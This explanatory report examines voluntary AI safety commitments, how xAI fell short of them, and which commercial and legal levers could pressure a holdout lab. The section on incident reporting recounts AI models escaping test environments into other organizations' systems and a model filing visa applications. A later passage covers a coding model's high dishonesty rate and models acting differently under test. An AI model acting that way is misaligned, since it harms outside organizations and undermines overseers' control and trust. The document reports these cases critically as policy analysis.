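# When a domestic AI lab rejects voluntary safety norms: the levers that remain

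## Voluntary AI safety norms and what it means to hold out

A voluntary AI safety norm is a practice, such as publishing test results before a release, that governments, researchers and rival firms expect of an AI company but no law requires. Much of what US companies do about the gravest risks of their models is voluntary in this sense. Those risks include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that act outside their makers' control. Companies have written most of the norms into public pledges to governments, with no penalties for breaking them.

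A holdout is a company that openly refuses such a norm, or accepts it in name without carrying it out, while its main rivals largely comply. A practice that most firms skip is only an aspiration, so a firm that skips it is not a holdout. When five of six firms pay for careful testing, the sixth can get to market sooner by not doing so, and the public bears whatever risk its model carries.

### What the norms are

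The most basic norm is testing for dangerous abilities. Before a release, the company's staff and outside specialists try to make the model do harm, which is called red-teaming. Eight companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in September 2023. The document calls for testing whether a model makes it easier to design or acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems, or copy itself.

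A safety framework is a company's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In most frameworks, the company sets thresholds of ability in advance and must have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches one. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards are usually security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can get the model to do. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish such a framework.

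An outsider learns little from the mere fact that a company has a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

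A system card is a report, published with a model, that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Outside evaluators are people from outside the company who test the model or check the safeguards. The term covers everyone from experts hired for a week of red-teaming to an auditor who reports to the board, so a claim of "external testing" needs clarification.

Incident reporting is the newest of the five norms. A company tells the government, and sometimes the public, when a model has done something it should not have. A series of such incidents in 2026 made the practice more prominent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI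 also disclosed incidents. In October a White House task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

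### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The signatories promised to red-team their models, publish reports, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, and help users recognize AI-made images and sound. The promises about particular models did not apply to products already on the market. The July version covered only future models superior to the systems then available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained. The September version covered models more powerful overall than the best the company itself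 had built, so the threshold varied by company.

The second round went further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below set thresholds, but the companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

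US policy then shifted back and forth but remained mostly voluntary. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed some requirements on developers. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order creating a voluntary review of the strongest models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

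The third and current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX.

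The Accord describes four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out. First, the company needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all the layers below. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

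The Accord had no timeline or means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a mechanism to uphold it. Drawing on reporting by Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

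The task force set deadlines on December 3, 2026, after meeting the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and, in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, "will aim" to have had its board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

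| Norm | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Red-teaming for major releases | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Safety framework | None; safety procedures go into public reports | Published, with thresholds | Internal controls; no duty to publish |
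| System card | Public report for each significant release | Public reporting of abilities and limits | None |
| Outside evaluators | External red-teaming | Outside results considered "as appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Incident reports | Work toward sharing information on risks | Work toward sharing information | None in the four layers; the task force told labs in October to report |

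The Accord has stronger rules than its predecessors on who checks the company's work, but it requires less public disclosure, and its reports go to the board.

### Why anyone expected the promises to hold

Supporters of voluntary pledges knew there were no penalties for breaking them. They expected other pressures to make labs comply, and the pledges show which ones.

Public comparison was one lever. If every company publishes a framework and a system card, outsiders can compare them and name the company that falls short, as anyone can using METR's comparison. This depends entirely on publication, so the Accord's inward-facing reports are a step back for anyone outside the companies.

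Peers were also supposed to help. The 2023 signatories agreed to join a forum for sharing standards, and the Accord's signatories are to keep meeting. A rival's safety researchers are probably better placed than any journalist to notice that a test is missing or too easy, though they have commercial reasons to criticize and sometimes to keep quiet.

Another argument for the norms was customers' trust. The 2023 commitments justify red-teaming partly as a way of "ensuring public confidence in AI", and Huang made the same case at the Accord's signing, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The argument assumes that customers can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one and would change supplier over the difference.

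The hope of avoiding regulation was probably the strongest of these pressures in 2023. The companies intended their commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes an administration moving "urgently on regulatory action". A firm that broke its commitments could expect to strengthen the case for a stricter law. Some supporters wanted a law anyway, including the Center for AI Safety, which praised the signatories in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped the commitments would set the stage for binding rules.

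By late 2026 that threat had faded at the federal level. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Trump argues for self-policing on the grounds that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. This has some merit as a point about expertise, but much less as an argument against penalties, because a government can punish a broken promise without being able to build the product. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks.

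### Three kinds of holdout

The simplest case is open refusal, in which a company declares that it will not follow a norm and usually gives its reasons. The facts are then not in dispute, and critics can answer the company's argument. But declining to sign a particular document is not refusal, because what matters is the company's practice. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the Accord, but both joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments and have published safety frameworks.

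A company that signs but does not comply is harder to deal with, because it can point to its signature. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are missing from METR's list of firms with published frameworks, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The commitments cover only frontier models, however, so a firm that does not build them could fairly say they don't apply to it. A firm can also comply only in part, by publishing its framework late or leaving out the conditions for stopping. xAI, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the Accord, is a holdout more because of what it has done than what it has said.

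A quiet lapse occurs when a company that once followed the norm stops without announcing it. For example, it might start publishing system cards weeks after releasing the models they describe, and later stop publishing them. The Seoul text offers a fair way to distinguish a lapse from an honest change of mind. Companies may alter their approach as the science develops, but they undertook to explain the changes, with reasons, in public updates. A lab that weakens a pledge and says so, as several have, is revising the norm openly, and people can object. People can discover a silent change only if somebody has kept the earlier version.

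### Why "domestic" matters

The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. A domestic holdout has the same home government as the companies that keep the norm. Of the six Seoul signatories that have no framework on METR's list, only IBM and Inflection are headquartered in the United States. All six signatories of the Accord are headquartered there.

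Which tools make sense depends on whether the company is foreign or domestic. Against a foreign company, a government can restrict chip exports or bar the product from its market. Those tools are poorly suited to a company whose data centers, staff and customers are mostly at home. But the government is often a customer of a domestic company, and its courts have jurisdiction over the managers. The company also raises money and hires engineers in the same markets as its rivals.

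Rivals who agree to shun a domestic competitor may break antitrust law. A domestic company can also lobby its government, which may see it as a national asset. That is more likely under a president who, in Basu's account, increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

### The levers

A lever is something the holdout needs (money, computing power, customers, insurance or staff) that others can make conditional on safety practice. Joint action and the law, which work a little differently, bring the total to seven.

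- Government agencies can write testing and disclosure into their contracts and turn away bidders who will not accept the terms.
- Cloud providers, chip suppliers and app stores can make safety practice a condition of service.
- Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, when a company cannot show that its controls work.
- Investors can demand safety disclosures before they put money in, though a founder who holds most of the votes can ignore them afterward.
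- Employees and recruits can press for changes from inside, report what they see, or take their skills elsewhere.
- Companies that keep the norm can act together, for instance by setting a common standard, as long as they stay clear of an illegal boycott.
- Regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can turn to laws already in force, which in some cases reach conduct that the voluntary pledges only discourage.

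## Establishing what a lab has rejected and what it depends on

Before choosing a lever, critics need a norm-by-norm record of what the company promised and what it did. Without it, they tend to demand things the company already does or never agreed to. They also need a list of what the company depends on others for and could not easily replace, so that they don't threaten to take away things it can do without.

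### Step one: the record

The record needs a row for each norm, with the exact wording the company accepted, the date, the models it covers, what the company then did, and any reason it gave. The exact wording matters because it can leave large exceptions. Under the July 2023 White House commitments, for instance, a signatory could release a model without testing it and still keep its commitments, as long as the model was no stronger than those already available.

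The record should also cover rivals' conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four best-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. It would therefore be unfair to call a fifth company a holdout for lacking such a pledge.

A company's own dated documents are the best evidence of what it promised, but much weaker evidence that its claims about itself are true. Test results that outsiders can repeat are better for checking those claims. The record can include allegations as long as it labels them as such. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports one example.

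Someone also has to save copies, because companies edit their pages. In August 2025 xAI deleted the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, from a safety report a day or two after publishing it, without changing the "last updated" date. A search for "xAI" alone will also miss some of the newest evidence, because the company's name has changed. After the merger with SpaceX, xAI's documents began to appear under the name SpaceXAI, and by October 2026 SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) used a third name for the same legal entity.

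### How outsiders score companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the evidence cutoff of December 31, 2024.

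Anyone can repeat this method, which is its great strength. Its main weakness is that a zero can mean either that the company did nothing or that it published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish. This problem is probably worst for model weight security, since a firm with good security has reasons not to describe it. The average score there was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. The scores can also be too generous. For example, one indicator is whether the company takes steps to protect children, and almost any large company can produce a document that earns that point.

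xAI is missing from the study because it never signed the White House commitments. To score it this way, someone would have to write new indicators from the Seoul text.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on expert judgment. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators across six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

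xAI scored 0.65, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ 4.3. That is an F, and it took the company from fourth place to seventh. xAI's best grades were Ds for its safety framework and for information sharing. It got Fs for governance, for existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control) and for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that users had made Grok produce sexualized images of minors.

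The change in rank exaggerates the drop, since only 0.23 points separate fifth-place Z.ai from seventh-place xAI. The gap between xAI and Meta, which scored 1.32, is more meaningful. No company got more than a C+.

The index has its own weaknesses. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with a policy position. One is whether the company answered the survey, and this was the first time xAI did not. The other is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026, before xAI published its newest documents.

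In a narrower assessment covering only what companies wrote, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own grades on frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

### xAI's record

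xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so owed the public a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft and promised an updated version within three months. May 2025 passed without one.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Google and OpenAI had also published some safety reports late, but that xAI appeared to have skipped publication altogether. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed.

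On August 20, about six weeks after the release, xAI published both missing documents, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). "Model card" is xAI's term for a system card. The framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set written with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

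The limit on restricted questions was a sensible start, although xAI did not specify whether it applied to users who try to get around the safeguards. The honesty limit was much worse because it set the maximum lying rate at 50%, which is very lenient, and did not count evasive answers as lies. xAI used the honesty test as its measure of loss-of-control risk, but a model with dangerous aims could answer honestly whenever it suspected a test. xAI acknowledged that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. It also claimed, without offering evidence, that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models.

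About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded the honesty limit. Its model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the card that a coding tool with weaker abilities posed little risk. That may be true, but the framework contained no exception for coding tools.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of harmful requests in its reasoning mode. That is above the 1-in-20 limit, but the test used a different set of questions, covering all of xAI's safety policy, so the figure doesn't show whether the model met the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results from a modified version of MASK, so they can't be compared directly with the old limit.

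The framework has changed twice. xAI's December version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), kept both limits. The company wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The August version had focused on events with more than a hundred deaths.

The bigger revision came after the index's evidence cutoff. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, adopts terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and makes acceptable risk a condition of public release. But it replaces both numerical limits with "risk tiers" that xAI does not publish, so outsiders can no longer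 catch the company breaking its own rule, as they did with Grok Code Fast 1. It also drops the section on public transparency and third-party review, which had only listed things the company "may" publish.

Meanwhile, xAI began publishing its model cards much more promptly. Grok 4.5 went public on July 9, 2026, the date PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) had given in advance. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) noted that the model had no card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated five days after the release.

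For the next model, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are both dated August 12. Five days later, the company corrected the card's results on honesty and self-harm and listed the corrections in a public changelog. Releasing a model with wrong safety results is not ideal, but correcting them publicly was far better than the silent edit of 2025. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September, and Deutscher (2026) presented it as a safer model in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

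| Norm | What xAI accepted | What xAI did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Seoul, 2024; Accord, 2026 | Published no results for Grok 4 until six weeks after release | Publishes results; index reviewers found no tests of AI research ability |
| Safety framework | Seoul, due February 2025 | Final version six months late; broke its honesty limit within about a week | Published, with no public limits for release |
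| System card | Seoul (public reporting of abilities and limits) | Six weeks late for Grok 4, five days for Grok 4.5, same day for Grok 4.6 | Complied for Grok 4.6 |
| Outside evaluators | Seoul, "as appropriate"; Accord | Cited outside cyber tests without naming the tester | Must hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Incident reports | Seoul (work toward sharing information) | Promised reports to authorities where the law requires them | Promises no more than the law demands |

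xAI began publishing system cards about a year ago, so critics would now do better to demand that it publish its risk tiers and name the person who can stop a release. Index reviewers found no defined decision-making authority in xAI's framework and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also complained that thresholds are rarely numerical at any company, so xAI's shift to vaguer thresholds has made it more like its rivals.

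### Is the refusal reasoned dissent?

Some refusals deserve an answer more than they deserve pressure, and the case for refusing is stronger than supporters of the norms usually admit.

Large companies helped write many of the norms, and the norms suit them. The six top scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the biggest labs set up. Those companies may have scored highest because they try harder, because they signed earlier, or because they had promised things they already did. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord, so a new entrant could reasonably see it as a competitor's idea of good behavior.

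Cost is another objection. A company needs roughly the same specialists to test a model for bioweapons risk whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the expense falls hardest on new companies. Wang and colleagues also found that some commitments were so vague that it was unclear what would fulfill them, and that others, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that mostly do not build models.

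Experts also dispute the risks. xAI described loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and it is right that nobody has a settled way to test for them. A lab that rejects the norms could add that complying has not made its rivals safe, since the index's reviewers called even the top-ranked labs' work on existential safety "entirely inadequate". A company that believes all this, and has a better safeguard to offer, may do more good by refusing openly than by signing a document it considers empty.

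Whether a refusal counts as reasoned dissent depends mostly on the lab's conduct. A reasoned dissenter objects to the content of the norm and gives its reasons when it refuses, before anyone catches it not complying. It offers a safeguard that covers the same risk and that outsiders can check. It also behaves consistently, so a lab that signed a commitment in Seoul and raised objections only after missing the deadline would not qualify.

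The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that shows companies how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, before those duties took effect, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, publicly announced that Meta would not sign. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Lawyers could check the second claim by comparing the two texts. Kaplan offered no substitute for the code, but the Act bound Meta whether it signed or not.

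Meta's later conduct counts in its favor. It rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 index, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for outsiders who find catastrophic risks. Reviewers still faulted it for not disclosing its thresholds. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but scored half as much as Meta, so whether a lab has signed is a poor guide to its safety practices.

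xAI's own conduct in 2025 does not pass as dissent. It had accepted the Seoul commitments without public objection, and it gave no reason for releasing Grok 4 without a card. It did later offer something like an alternative safeguard, arguing in its August framework that the public can watch Grok's behavior on the social network X and that the company responds quickly to what it sees there. This is real scrutiny of a kind, and it has exposed embarrassing behavior. But it works only after release, and nobody on X sees a private conversation about making a pathogen. xAI made the same point elsewhere in the document, where it wrote that private use of AI limits what outside reports can catch.

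### Step two: the map of dependencies

Once the record shows a refusal that pressure might change, the next step is to list what the company needs from others. It helps to ask how large each dependency is, how quickly the company could replace it, and who exactly would withdraw it. The last answer needs to be a person who can make that decision, such as the head of procurement at a particular bank, because "customers" as a group cannot.

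A lever binds, meaning that it gives the company a reason to change, when

*p* × (*L* − *S*) > *G*

Here *L* is what the company would lose if the partner withdrew, *S* is what it would recover from substitutes, and *p* is the chance that the partner would withdraw over this issue. *G* is what the company gains by refusing, such as saving money on testing, releasing earlier, and avoiding awkward disclosures. All amounts should cover the same period.

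Nobody outside the company knows *p*, so it is often easier to calculate how large *p* would have to be, which is *G* divided by (*L* − *S*), and then ask whether anyone would believe such a threat.

Several weak levers can add up, because the company faces the sum of the expected losses. They can also strengthen each other, because the company can turn to a substitute only if the substitute's owner has not made the same demand. But the test assumes that the decision-maker cares about the money, which is uncertain at SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes.

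### SpaceX's dependencies

SpaceX had to publish its finances to sell shares in 2026, which makes it unusually easy to see what xAI depends on. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, including xAI's results. The AI segment, which covers Grok, X and the computing business, brought in $3.2 billion of this, or 17%, and had an operating loss of $6.36 billion.

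| What SpaceX needs | Size | How replaceable | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink and other internet customers | $11.4 billion of 2025 revenue | Hard to replace, but few have any reason to care about Grok | Millions of separate subscribers and firms |
| Launch customers | $4.1 billion of 2025 revenue | A few very large buyers | Federal agencies and satellite operators |
| Users and advertisers on Grok and X | Most of the AI segment's $3.2 billion | Slowly | Consumers, advertisers, app stores |
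| Anthropic's computing contract | About $15 billion a year | Probably quickly, while chips are scarce | Anthropic's management |
| AI chips | A large part of $12.7 billion in AI capital spending in 2025 | Very few alternatives | Nvidia and other chipmakers |

Many AI labs depend on cloud providers, but SpaceX owns its main data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, which together provide about one gigawatt of computing power, so no cloud provider can switch Grok off. Grok's customers also have less leverage than one might expect, because the AI business already spends far more than they pay, and Starlink's profits and outside capital cover part of the difference.

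The largest single item is a contract with a rival, Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with lower fees in the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). At the full rate, Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year, or 80% of what SpaceX earned in 2025. After the first three months, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. On paper, Anthropic, which is known for its safety norms, could withdraw this money from SpaceX, which has been slow to follow them.

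Suppose, for illustration, that refusing a norm is worth $200 million a year to SpaceX. Under the test, how likely withdrawal must be for the lever to bind then depends almost entirely on how fast SpaceX could find another use for the chips.

| If Anthropic left | Revenue lost in the first year | Chance of withdrawal needed |
|---|---|---|
| New tenant after one month, same price | $1.25 billion | 16% |
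| New tenant after six months, 20% lower price | $9 billion | 2.2% |
| No other use for the chips | $15 billion | 1.3% |

The one-month case looks closest to the truth in 2026. The notice period would give SpaceX three months to find a new tenant before the payments stopped. SpaceX told investors that it expected to sign more such contracts and could take capacity back for its own models. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Google has also agreed to rent chips, and SpaceX still had to build the capacity for that deal. With customers already waiting for chips it has not yet installed, SpaceX does not have much to fear from losing a tenant.

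This lever would work only if SpaceX believed there was roughly a one-in-six chance that Anthropic would leave over Grok's safety practices. Anthropic needs the chips to run its own products, so a threat to leave would be hard to believe. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could move more easily and SpaceX would struggle to find a new tenant, so the contract would become a much stronger lever.

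SpaceX also depends on outside chipmakers. It warned investors that a shortage of AI processors would materially harm its business, and its plan to make its own with Tesla and Intel was still only a general framework in mid-2026. A chipmaker that refused to sell to SpaceX could stop Grok's growth, though the chips already installed would keep running. But the chipmaker would lose one of its largest customers. The partners who could hurt SpaceX most generally also earn the most from it, which makes them less likely to act.

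### A lab that rents everything

A small lab, by contrast, could lose more by refusing than it saves. A lab with revenue of $60 million a year might rent all its computing power from a single cloud provider, and following the norms might require it to spend $3 million a year on testing and an outside evaluator. If the provider suspended its account, the lab might lose $20 million in business while it moved to another. The lost income would be tiny for the provider, so a 30% chance that it enforces its terms is believable. The expected loss is then $6 million, twice the $3 million the lab would save by refusing. If the other providers had the same terms, the lab could lose all $60 million, and the expected loss would rise to $18 million.

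Dependence can go further than this. Cursor, which makes coding tools, agreed in April 2026 to take computing power from SpaceX, and a linked agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor.

The levers therefore work best on the firms with the best excuse for not testing. Testing would cost the imaginary lab 5% of its revenue, while the $200 million assumed for SpaceX is about 1%. For a small lab, it may be fairer and more effective to reduce *G* before anyone threatens its account, for example by giving it access to shared tests or to an evaluator that larger companies help pay for.

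## What a bad safety reputation costs, and how one holdout loosens the rules of others

Supporters of voluntary norms hope that companies that break them will suffer from a bad reputation. Economists have found that this penalty can be very large in other industries, but mostly when a company has harmed the people it does business with.

### Measuring the penalty

A reputational penalty is the part of a firm's loss after misconduct that comes from partners trading with it less or on worse terms. Customers leave, suppliers want cash in advance and lenders charge more. Outsiders can't see most of this, so economists estimate it from the share price, which reflects the profits that investors expect:

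Reputational penalty = fall in market value − fines and damages − cost of repairs

To estimate how much market value a firm lost because of the news, researchers subtract the overall stock market's movement that day from the firm's. If the firm's shares drop 10% and the market drops 2%, the news accounts for about 8%. Researchers multiply that percentage by the firm's market value the day before. If the news came out in stages, they add up the losses for each day.

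The penalty is whatever is left over, so it includes any errors in the other terms. For example, if investors expect a larger fine than the researchers assume, the difference will look like lost reputation. The method would also be hard to apply to xAI, because AI brings in only a small part of SpaceX's revenue and the effect of news about Grok could easily be masked by news about rockets and Starlink.

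Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) applied the method to accounting fraud in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. They took all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought over misrepresented finances from 1978 through 2002 and followed them until late 2005. For fraud, the method needs one more subtraction, because false accounts inflate the share price and part of the later fall only corrects that inflation.

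The 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the losses to the price correction, 8.8% to legal penalties and 66.6% to lost reputation. On those proportions, a firm worth $1 billion would lose $380 million, including about $33 million from legal penalties and $253 million from lost reputation. The true losses were probably larger, since many firms left the stock exchange before all the bad news came out. Firms also lost more reputation if they relied heavily on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings that partners take on trust.

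*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational penalty for pollution. The asset manager Mirova gives the main figures in a summary of the same title. The sample covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. In the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, more than the 0.62% that its shares lost. Outside the cases that the press first reported at settlement, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall in share price, too little to distinguish statistically from zero.

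That sample predates social media, but *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. Average legal penalties had risen but had shrunk relative to the firms' value.

The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. Investors who bought shares or suppliers who gave credit on the strength of false accounts lose money, so they have good reason to distrust the firm next time. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may never buy anything from it, and its customers get the same goods as before, so the polluter's losses come mainly through the legal system.

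This is a problem for voluntary norms, which carry no fines. If a polluter's shareholders lose only about as much as the company pays in legal penalties, the shareholders of a lab that endangers strangers without breaking any law might lose almost nothing.

### Which kind of harm AI does

Some AI failures harm paying customers. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company suffers the loss and can change supplier. Honesty tests also measure a failure that harms customers, because a coding model that lies under pressure is a worse product. xAI's customers therefore had their own reasons to care that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's honesty limit.

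Help with a biological weapon is more like pollution, though potentially far worse. Most of the victims would not be the company's customers. The model would have done what the customer who misused it asked, and it would work as well as before for everyone else. A large enough catastrophe might ruin the company, but the damage could be many times what the company is worth, and the penalty would come too late to prevent the harm.

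Other cases fall in between. When a model breaks into another organization's systems, the victim may have no dealings with the lab, but customers who have given the same model access to their networks will wonder whether it will do the same to them.

A missing system card harms nobody directly, so most customers will ignore it unless they take it as a sign of careless engineering. Critics can sometimes show them that a skipped test affects the product they are paying for, but this argument doesn't work for every norm. A bank has little commercial reason to care whether its chatbot's maker tested for bioweapons risk. It has much more reason to care if the maker falsely claimed to have tested. A lab that deceives its customers or investors about safety wrongs the people it does business with, so its case would look more like accounting fraud than like pollution, which mostly harms outsiders.

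### What happened when the chemical industry policed itself

The US chemical industry once tried something similar to the AI pledges. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

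The program did not specify how much pollution was acceptable. Firms set their own targets, much as the Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, and graded themselves once a year. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had an industry body that inspected plants. A board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had never expelled one when King and Lenox evaluated the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

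King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 to 160 took part in the program. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, but so were firms that polluted more than their peers.

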